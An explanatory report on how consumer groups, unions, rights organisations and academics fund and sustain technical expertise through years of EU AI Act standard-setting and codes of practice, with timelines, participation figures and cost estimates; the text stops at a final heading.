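# How Public-Interest Groups Sustain Technical Expertise in Multi-Year AI Rulemaking

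## What is public-interest expertise in AI rulemaking, and why is it hard to sustain?

Public-interest expertise in AI rulemaking is the knowledge that consumer groups, trade unions, rights organisations and academics without a commercial stake in the outcome bring to the detailed rules that put AI laws into effect. Rulemaking here begins after the legislature has finished its work, and it covers agency regulations, codes of practice and technical standards that a government has requested. This expertise is hard to sustain because the work runs for years and public-interest participants often depend on short grants or unpaid time, while companies can send paid staff.

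The European Union offers the fullest example. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, three years after the committee that writes most of the technical detail started work.

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements, such as that a machine must be safe, and left the details to technical standards. The AI Act applies the same method to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that serve as safety components in regulated products and those that companies or authorities use in fields such as employment, education and migration. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out that standards bodies can draw on the engineers who build the systems and on existing international standards, so the results tend to be technically sound and usable. But they worry that a method designed for health and safety now also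 has to deal with fundamental rights, where the "technical" choices are often political.

### From a legal duty to a technical test

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The article, which the European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces as amended in 2026, does not specify how to measure bias or set a threshold for it.

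Suppose a company sells a tool that picks job applicants for interview, and that 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women who apply meet the employer's criteria. A tool that makes no mistakes treats the sexes alike if the test is the error rate, but favours men by 50% to 30% if the test is the selection rate. An engineer could equalise the selection rates, but only by making the tool pick some people who do not meet the criteria or reject some who do. Somebody has to decide which test counts and how large a gap is too large.

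That job falls largely to JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI of CEN and CENELEC, the two private European standards organisations that the European Commission asked to write the Act's standards. James Davenport of the University of Bath convenes one of its working groups. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft bias standard as it stood in June 2025. The draft had clauses on managing bias, assessing it in datasets, and reducing it in raw data and in the labels people attach to data. Beside the clause on "measures of bias", Davenport had written "help welcomed". Four years after the committee began, the question in the hiring example was still open to anyone with the knowledge and time to help answer it.

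Such a text becomes a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished text and, if the assessment is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication triggers the presumption of conformity, under which a system built to the standard counts as complying with the Act to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company may prove compliance some other way, but few are likely to want to, so the committee's clause on measuring bias will probably determine what the legal duty means in practice.

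A code of practice has a weaker effect. It is a voluntary document, drawn up under the Act, that companies can follow to show that they meet certain duties. The best-known code covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate. The code is nevertheless the main compliance tool for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any standards for them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates. The Commission also writes guidelines, which explain how it reads the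 law.

### A calendar that keeps moving

JTC 21 grew out of earlier preparatory work. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the committee in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the Act. According to the European Commission, the committee started work on 1 June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission formally requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

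The legal dates then moved to fit the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. Parliament and Council replaced the link with fixed dates and gave the late standards, along with late national authorities, as a reason for the delay. The Omnibus bears the date 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. (The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May for its adoption, which does not match the Official Journal.)

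The last column of the table counts the months from the committee's first day.

| Date | Event | Months since JTC 21 began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2021 | JTC 21 starts work | 0 |
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards | 23 |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 38 |
| April 2025 | First deadline for the standards | 46 |
| August 2025 | Second deadline for the standards | 50 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk rules | 62 |
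| 14 October 2026 | First harmonised standard takes legal effect | 64 |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 78 |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 86 |

The only harmonised standard in place by December 2026 is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that AI providers must run. Its last stages alone took a year. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft to their members for comment in October 2025 and approved the text in June 2026, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). ANEC, a European consumer body that specialises in standards, had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In late October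 the other standards, including those on data and bias, were still in development.

On the dates in the table, an organisation that hired one specialist in June 2021 and planned around the first deadline would have budgeted for 46 months of salary, but it needs 86 to keep that person until the last high-risk rules start. If it had relied on three-year grants, the first would have run out two months before the Act entered into force, and the second would run out in mid-2027, half a year before the first high-risk duties apply.

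The Omnibus also added work. The Commission must now request further standards that combine the AI Act with older product laws. By August 2027 it must also issue guidelines on how these laws overlap and adopt legal acts specifying where the older laws already give equal protection. Guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is due a month later. One specialist could perhaps have followed the bias standard from start to finish, but following all of this work at once takes several people.

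Delay affects companies and rights organisations differently. A company that sells high-risk hiring tools has to pay its standards staff for longer, but it also avoids the cost of complying for 16 more months. A rights organisation also has to pay for longer, and the protection it wanted starts later. It gains more time to influence the drafts that are still open, but it can use that time only if it can afford to keep participating.

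Even a complaint about the process can take more than a year to resolve. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had done too little to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The decision came on 25 November 2026, 16 months later and six weeks after the first standard had taken effect. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, noted that the Commission was working to bring in more civil society participants, and suggested ways to open up the procedure.

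### Why the money does not appear by itself

Many more people apply for jobs through AI tools than sell them, but the applicants' side is usually not the better funded. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that all its members share, such as a strict rule on bias, those who paid nothing benefit too. A self-interested member will therefore pay for the whole effort only if their own gain exceeds the cost.

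Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs €700,000 to follow a standard for seven years. Ten companies would each save €5 million from a lenient clause, and 50 million job applicants would each gain €1 from a strict one. Each group has €50 million at stake, so a member would gain by paying the full cost alone only if its share of the benefit were above 1.4%. Each company's share is 10%, so any one of them would rationally pay the full cost. Each applicant's share is 0.000002%, and asking all of them for a little over a cent each would cost more than it raised. Olson called groups like the applicants "latent". He thought that they act only under compulsion or when contributors receive something that others do not, as when a union offers its members insurance.

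Lewis and colleagues write that most participants in standards work come from large multinationals that can sustain teams of experienced experts, while people from non-governmental organisations, small firms and universities struggle to keep contributing. They take this point from an earlier legal study and do not count the participants in JTC 21, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of the balance in that committee. Small firms struggle even though they have a commercial stake, as Olson's argument predicts, because each one's share of the benefit is small and the large firms will pay anyway. Unequal participation also raises concerns about the content of the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's part in standard-setting, together with the discretion that the Act leaves to providers, could dilute the limits on AI agents, which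 are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Olson's model is too pessimistic in one respect. Consumer bodies, unions and rights groups exist, and some have followed the AI standards from the start, partly because people care about things that bring them no private gain and partly because someone other than the beneficiaries pays. Goodwill can bring a volunteer to a first meeting, but attending meetings for seven years requires a salary, so the group depends on an outside funder who may lose interest before the process ends.

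EU law recognises this imbalance but does not correct it. Article 40 directs participants in standards work to seek "balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders", but it provides no funding for this. An older regulation on standardisation makes certain European bodies for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms eligible for EU funds. They are known as Annex III organisations, after the annex that describes them. University researchers and digital-rights groups not covered by that annex have to find funding elsewhere.

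### What leaves when a person leaves

Money matters so much because people hold the expertise. Part of it is technical: in the hiring example, someone has to know that a system can have equal error rates without equal selection rates, or the reverse, and be able to propose a test that an engineer could run. Legal knowledge is a separate skill, and it goes out of date. The original Article 10(5) allowed providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. Davenport reported in 2025 that his group was leaving this paragraph out of its standards, partly because the committee lacked specific knowledge of how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". A year later the Omnibus deleted the paragraph and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a, so anyone who had mastered the old text had to learn the new one.

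Participants also need to understand procedure. People cannot join JTC 21 directly. Davenport advised would-be contributors to ask their national standards body, the country's member organisation in CEN or CENELEC, to nominate them. Newcomers then have to learn when a draft is open to comment, who votes on it, and when an objection can still change the text.

The hardest part of this expertise to replace is the memory of earlier compromises. The standards refer to one another. In Davenport's outline, the clauses on correcting data refer to the bias standard, and the clause on data poisoned by attackers refers to the work on cybersecurity. A concession in one document can therefore quietly undo a gain in another. Someone who sat through the argument remembers that a weak-looking sentence was accepted in exchange for a stronger one elsewhere, and will notice when a later draft keeps the weak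 sentence and drops the strong one. Files and minutes record some of this, but seldom the reasons. A company with a team of experts can lose one and have the others brief the replacement, but when an organisation's only specialist leaves at the end of a contract, the successor starts from the published drafts.

### What a payment model has to settle

Any scheme to pay for this work has to settle who pays, when the money arrives, what it buys, and who judges which groups qualify and whether their work was good enough. Long rulemaking makes each of these harder to settle. Taxpayers, foundations, the regulated companies or an expert's own employer could pay, and each has a different reason to stop. Payment after the work suits an organisation with reserves, but a small group needs the money before the first meeting. The money could buy a salary, a project, hours in a particular proceeding, or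 a result. Payment for results could leave a group waiting more than five years, as long as the first AI Act standard took, or even longer, since the other standards are still unfinished. If the regulator judges the groups, they depend on a body they may need to criticise, while a foundation's priorities may change before the committee has finished a single clause.

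## How did civil society and academics take part in the EU's AI codes of practice?

Civil society groups and academics took part in the EU's AI codes by answering consultations, attending online meetings and commenting on drafts, without pay. Small panels of independent experts wrote the texts. The Commission has run this procedure twice, for general-purpose AI models (2024 to 2025) and for the marking and labelling of AI-generated content (2025 to 2026). Each code took less than a year, compared with more than five years for the first AI Act standard. An organisation following a code therefore needed a specialist to be available for a few short periods, at times it could not choose, rather than for seven years.

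### Getting into the process

The AI Act gives civil society and academics a weak claim to a role in drafting codes of practice. Under Article 56, the European AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, may invite the companies that provide those models to help draw up a code. Civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

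On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation and, separately, a call for people who wanted to follow the drafting. They had less than four weeks to apply, until 25 August, during the summer holidays. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set stricter conditions for civil society than for academics. A civil society organisation needed a presence in the EU, an entry in the EU's Transparency Register of lobbyists, a legitimate interest in the subject and evidence that it represented a wider group of affected people. The AI Office encouraged organisations without such evidence to work through one that had it. An academic had to show expertise in only one of the code's topics, could live anywhere in the world, and joined as an individual rather than on behalf of a university.

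The drafters used the almost 430 submissions to the consultation for their first text. The European Commission reported in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September. Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models: how to assess them, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should manage them internally. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs.

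### Three drafts in four months

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote every draft. Participants received each one when it came out, discussed it in their groups and could submit written comments.

| Draft | Published | Group meetings | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | week of 18 November | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | week of 13 January | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
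| Third | 11 March 2025 | week of 17 March | 30 March 2025 | 19 |

The 27 days for comments on the second draft included Christmas and New Year. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) listed the deadline for written comments on a Wednesday and the meetings on governance and copyright on the Thursday and Friday of the same week. Participants in those groups therefore could not use what they heard from the chairs in their written comments on that draft.

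The third draft, which the Commission had expected in the week of 17 February, came about three weeks late. Participants said it arrived without notice, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Anyone who had set aside time in late February to read the draft had to find time again in March. The report is the most detailed account of the process from the civil society side. It draws on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and is critical of the process, as its title suggests.

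The third draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk, and came in four separate documents. The chairs added an executive summary and an interactive website to make commenting easier, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The meetings left little room for discussion. Each group had about 300 members, and ten preselected speakers had a turn at each video meeting, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, an article in the law journal MediaLaws. Three meetings of a group offered 30 turns, so nine in ten members never spoke, even if nobody spoke twice. Some people spoke more than once. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions "multiple occasions" on which Catelijne Muller, the expert from this small Dutch organisation, presented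 its views to the working groups.

Everyone else could answer polls or submit questions through an online tool. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees said they could not unmute themselves and sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said participants had no chat function either, only emojis.

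Small groups could have saved time by dividing the reading among themselves, but they did not know who else was taking part. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wrote down every name she saw on screen and later looked them up to find possible allies.

That left written comments as the main way to be heard, and their number fell as the process went on. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft. For the later drafts, the AI Office used a general form and separate forms for the working groups, so only the second and third drafts can be compared fairly. Approximate numbers appear in correspondence on AskTheEU, a website through which people request EU documents. Between those two drafts, general responses fell from 229 to 158 and responses on risk assessment from 150 to 107, both drops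 of about 30%. Possible reasons include fatigue and the shorter deadline. The numbers do not separate companies from public-interest participants, so either group may have dropped out faster.

### How many hours it took

This table gives a rough estimate for one organisation that followed all four groups. The AI Office counted 18 working-group meetings and plenaries in its closing message to participants. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reproduced the message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The other inputs are assumptions.

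| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Application and opening consultation | one-off | 30 |
| Meetings | 18 meetings of 2 hours, plus 1 hour each for preparation and notes | 54 |
| Reading the drafts | 3 drafts, 16 hours each | 48 |
| Writing comments | 3 drafts, 4 groups, 8 hours each | 96 |
| Consulting members and allies | 3 drafts, 12 hours each | 36 |
| **Total** | | **264** |

This comes to 33 eight-hour days, or about 15% of a working year. At €100,000 a year for a specialist, it would cost €15,000, which is not a large sum even for a small organisation. The difficulty is that the hours are concentrated in short periods. Under the same assumptions, work on the text would have taken 60 hours in the ten working days after the first draft came out. Five meetings, the number in the January round, would have added another 15. That is 75 of a full-time employee's 80 hours, so this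 person could have done almost nothing else.

The estimate is probably too low for most groups, because it assumes a writer who already knows copyright law, model testing, cybersecurity and corporate governance. If comments took 16 hours per group instead of eight, the total would rise to 360 hours, and the load in those ten days in November would rise to 107 hours, more than one person can do. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, civil society organisations often had only one or two people for the entire process. A large company could assign a specialist to each group.

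Organisations coped partly by choosing which parts of the code to work on. ALLAI concentrated on the safety and security chapter. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, did more. According to its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, it took part in all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts, though these covered transparency and safety, not copyright. It praised the drafters' efforts to respond to feedback. Others also welcomed the inclusive process but found the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required to be barriers, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

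### Who took part

Published figures on who took part differ. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), put civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. CSIS reported that at the kick-off, more than two-thirds of participants were academics and individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% from model providers. That leaves at most 8%, or about 80 people, for civil society organisations, rightsholders and everyone else.

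Both could be right if EPD counted organisations, leaving out the academics who joined as individuals. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and 11% of those would be about 44 civil society bodies. But EPD gives no headcount or source and does not explain what it counted. The CSIS shares are safer to use because they describe one meeting of known size. By the end of the process the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, but it did not break down that total in its closing message.

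In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. According to the CSIS figures, they did heavily outnumber developers. But headcount mattered little in meetings where only ten people spoke, and model providers also had their own channel.

### The workshops for model providers

The chairs met model providers separately in every drafting round. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the workshops on the ground that providers were the code's main addressees and needed to discuss its content directly with the chairs. There is a good practical case for this, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company could carry out a particular test before releasing a model, and a voluntary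 code achieves little if companies refuse to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the whole exercise would be "a joke" without signatures.

Critics objected mainly to the imbalance between companies and civil society. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 of the companies invited to the workshops, nearly half, were from the United States. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible. That workshop came too late to help much, though MediaLaws overstates the problem in writing that civil society never had one.

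MediaLaws also argues that the arrangement contradicted Article 56, but the text of Article 56 only partly supports this. It requires the AI Office to aim to ensure that a code takes "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", including the people it affects, but it does not promise them the same access as providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the procedure as a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

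The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, and the Commission repeated the promise in December 2024. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes. The Commission did hold some minutes, according to correspondence on AskTheEU from Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying civil society's part in the code. He asked for documents about the process in December 2025, and the correspondence lists workshop minutes in five documents. Even if the minutes had arrived on time, they might not have helped much, because the Commission planned only "high-level" ones and the workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what.

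The imbalance seems to have grown towards the end. Other participants sent their last written comments on 30 March 2025. The chairs then worked on the final text in private, and, according to MediaLaws, consultations with providers continued. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a small number of leading US companies privileged access, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The Commission received the final code on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the rules took effect.

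By then some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, had walked out, while others stayed and protested in an open letter. One representative who stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let officials "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might lower even the bare minimum of protection.

### Who got paid

The AI Office did not pay the participants, chairs or vice-chairs. It told candidates for the chairs' posts to expect weekly work, with intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025, but the work ran more than two months longer. It also barred anyone with a financial interest that could affect their independence. These terms suited people whose employers would keep paying them while they worked on the code. A tenured academic might manage that, but it would be much harder for a freelance expert or a researcher on a short contract.

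Academics who joined as ordinary participants had to fit the work around their jobs. The first comment period fell in the middle of the autumn term and the second over the holidays. Because they took part as individuals, they probably could not present the work to their universities as an official duty. MediaLaws argues that the schedule favoured large organisations and penalised people who could not spend whole working days on the process, including single mothers and disabled people.

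The Commission paid two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to manage contact with participants and prepare meetings. Insiders told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the three also reviewed or summarised the written comments that fed into the drafts. The group objected because all three had ties to model providers. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Accenture, a partner of several of the providers, had bought Intellera, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Google and Meta.

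In June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest (Euronews, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, thought that such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The campaigners' report gives no example of a contractor distorting or leaving out a comment, but the volunteers who wrote comments still had reason to care who summarised them.

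### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The second code covers the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and on labelling deepfakes and some AI-written texts. The AI Office opened a call for participants on 4 September 2025, with a deadline of 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European AI Office announced drafting of Code of Practice*. The European Commission later extended the deadline to 9 October. This gave applicants five weeks outside the holiday season, an improvement on the previous year's August call.

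Participants answered a survey and attended meetings and workshops in January 2026. The drafters published a second version on 5 March, and the Commission accepted comments on it until 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The 25-day comment period was six days longer than the one for the third draft of the general-purpose code. The final text followed on 10 June, 53 days before the rules took effect, without a third draft for comment. Participants had one fewer round of comments than under the earlier code, and companies had a month longer to prepare.

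Fewer stakeholders contributed to the labelling code than to the earlier code for general-purpose AI. Six independent experts wrote the labelling code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The Commission had counted more than 1,000 for the general-purpose AI code.

Much of that fall probably comes from the narrower topic, labelling, and the way participants were counted. The AI Office invited deployers, the companies that use AI systems, through their associations. Each organisation could submit only one application for all its representatives, according to *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*, a summary by the audit firm BABL AI. The nearly 400 organisations approved for the general-purpose code may be a fairer comparison, and on that basis participation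 fell by about half. The Commission's notice of the second draft mentions written feedback from "hundreds of participants and observers", which is too vague to settle the matter.

The total shrank, but none of these figures separates civil society from industry, so civil society's share may have risen or fallen. Participation was again unpaid, and BABL AI notes that participants had to review drafts and contribute substantively.

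### Who keeps the codes up to date

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes after publication, especially as standards emerge. The AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, must also regularly check whether the codes are meeting their objectives. The article gives civil society no separate role in this work.

Companies that signed the general-purpose code already have a regular forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help them apply the code consistently and which the AI Office chairs, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By September 2026, that page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, and xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Joining the Taskforce is voluntary, and most signatories did, according to BABL AI's *EU AI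 Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*.

The Taskforce's job is to apply the code, not rewrite it, but the two can be hard to separate. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a company consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had already released theirs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported the AI Office's reply that companies could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards. Safety groups would have plenty to say about what counts as exceptional, but they are not members, so they learn of such discussions afterwards from the AI Office's reports. Rightsholders are not members either, though the same meeting dealt with a measure on telling them about the web crawlers that collect their work.

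Some participants have suggested changes for the next revision. Partnership on AI wants regular updates, with more detail on how independent evaluators should test models. MediaLaws suggests opening up the drafting, giving all groups fair access and setting timetables that people with other jobs can keep, but neither proposes paying people to take part.

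## What does it take to follow AI standards work for years?

Following one AI standard from the Commission's request until it takes legal effect requires a committee seat, roughly 35 working days a year, and more than three years of funding. The codes of practice required bursts of work on public drafts, whereas most of the argument over standards happens in closed working groups, long before outsiders can see the text.

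### The path of one standard

So far only EN 18286, the quality management standard, has completed the whole route. A quality management system is the set of internal procedures a company uses to check its own work, such as rules for who approves a design and how staff record test results.

| Stage | Date for EN 18286 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, revised June 2025 | European Commission |
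| Drafting | until October 2025 | Working Group 2, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | from 30 October 2025 | National standards bodies, after public comment |
| Formal approval | 11 June 2026 | National standards bodies |
| Assessment | between June and October 2026 | European Commission |
| Reference in the Official Journal | legal effect on 14 October 2026 | European Commission |

The enquiry date comes from iTeh's *prEN 18286*, an entry in an online standards catalogue, which also shows that the enquiry started 50 days late.

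At the request stage, a public-interest group can try to influence which duties the standards will cover. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it consults Annex III organisations directly before it submits a request. Other groups have to find out about the request themselves and write in uninvited. The work takes a few days at most, but a group has to do it before most people have heard of the standard.

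Drafting takes by far the most time. The experts look for wording that nobody strongly opposes rather than taking formal votes. A public-interest expert can propose text or object to a clause, but it is just as useful to still be there two meetings later when somebody tries to reopen it. The job is hard to share with colleagues because CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, so every colleague who wants to read a draft needs a seat. Its code of conduct also bars experts from revealing who said what.

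An outnumbered expert can appeal to the criteria that the Commission will apply to the final text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against a checklist and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. So if one person objects that "appropriate testing" specifies nothing measurable, the rest of the group has reason to listen, because the Commission can refuse to cite the text. The checklist probably also makes it harder for rights groups to argue for a duty to consult workers before installing a system, because under the checklist, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

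During the public enquiry anyone can comment, usually through a national standards body. DIN (2026), the German body, accepted comments on the EN 18286 draft from 20 February 2026, nearly four months after the European enquiry began, until 20 April. A copy cost at least €149.80, though DIN also lets registered users read open drafts online for free. Anyone who first saw the text when DIN opened comments had 59 days to understand a document that JTC 21's experts had been discussing for much longer.

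At the formal vote, national bodies accept or reject the finished text, so new technical arguments come too late. A public-interest expert can only lobby a national committee to vote no.

The Commission then assesses the standard. It often uses outside consultants, but for AI it relies on its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its science service, the Joint Research Centre. Participants have no formal role at this point. After the reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal, a national government or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. A consumer group would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

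### Who gets a seat and who gets a vote

Experts mainly join JTC 21 through a national standards body. Each body has a committee that shadows the European work, nominates experts and decides how the country will vote. In Germany, a DIN committee on "Foundational standards and conformity" was responsible for EN 18286. This is the only route that leads to a vote, but each expert is one voice in a national committee that may include many companies. CEN and CENELEC also weight the votes by population, so persuading a large country's committee counts for more than persuading a small one's.

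Annex III organisations can send experts without going through a national body. They can comment and give opinions on drafts but cannot vote. All four follow JTC 21: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) and Small Business Standards (SBS).

The groups' involvement varies. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC takes part in several and has contributed to the standards on risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ECOS mostly watches. SBS convenes Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286, and a convenor who runs the meetings may well have more influence on a draft than a country with a vote. But SBS represents firms with a commercial stake, so it is not a public-interest participant in the sense used here.

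Other European organisations can apply for liaison status, which lets them follow the work and comment but not vote. The Commission has a similar role, with seven officials registered as observers. The Commission also named three civil society groups that take an active part but are not on the Annex III list: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that checks algorithms for bias.

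A group with enough people would have one expert argue in the working group on behalf of a European organisation and another in a national committee. A group with one specialist has to choose between talking directly to the drafters and having some influence on a vote.

### What one standard costs

JTC 21 holds plenary meetings as well as working-group calls. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced a plenary for 12 to 15 May 2025 in Stavanger, Norway. According to ETUC, the next ran from 18 to 21 November in Copenhagen. The table estimates one year's work on one standard. The number and length of the plenaries come from JTC 21's calendar, and the other figures are assumptions.

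| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Working-group calls | 40 calls of 2 hours, plus 1 hour each to prepare | 120 |
| Reading drafts and writing comments | spread over the year | 60 |
| National committee | 10 meetings of 2 hours | 20 |
| Plenaries | 2 meetings of 4 days, plus 1 travel day each | 80 |
| **Total** | | **280** |

At the salary assumed earlier for the code of practice, €100,000 a year, 280 hours cost about €16,000. Two trips at €1,500 each and a national committee fee of €1,000 bring the total to about €20,000 a year. A group could spend less, since some national bodies charge no fee and people could join the Stavanger meeting online, though those who did would be likely to miss the informal conversations.

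EN 18286 took 41 months to go from the Commission's request to legal effect. Following it for that long at the same rate of work would take about 960 hours and cost about €68,000, more than four times the estimate for following the whole general-purpose AI code.

Each additional standard takes less time than the first, because the plenaries and the national committee require the same hours however many standards someone follows. On these assumptions, a half-time specialist could follow four standards if they understood bias testing, cybersecurity and risk management equally well and the calls did not overlap.

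These barriers have existed for years. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published interviews on civil society's role in AI standards, which identified the time required, opaque procedures and industry dominance as obstacles. In 2025 the Commission evaluated the EU's standardisation law and found that Annex III organisations still struggled with long processes, the cost of taking part, the governance of standards bodies, and a lack of awareness and skills. EU grants offset most of these organisations' costs.

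### The same subject in two systems

AI standards also come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations. The committee, SC 42, had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Public-interest participants need to follow it too, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text as a European one or develop a text jointly with ISO and IEC.

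The quality management standard shows why the choice matters. ISO and IEC had published a management system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and adopting it would have saved years of work. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act, partly because ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that sells a hiring tool could manage risk in the ISO sense by guarding against the loss of a contract, even if the tool kept rejecting qualified women. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own text.

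A standard drafted jointly with ISO/IEC is harder for European groups to influence. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the "home-grown" quality standard with ISO/IEC 24970, a joint text on how AI systems keep logs of their activity. Joint drafting saves European experts from writing everything twice, but anyone who wants to change a clause must also convince delegations from countries where the AI Act does not apply. National bodies then vote on the text in both the European and international systems. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that Annex III organisations still have difficulty contributing to international standards.

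Drafting a standard in Europe keeps the debate there, but someone still has to follow the international committee, SC 42. Spending two hours a year on each of its 48 open projects would take 96 hours, a third of the time needed to follow one standard properly. Developing a standard jointly with SC 42 is not necessarily faster, since EN 18286, drafted in Europe, reached its enquiry before the jointly developed logging standard did.

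### Two counts of the committee

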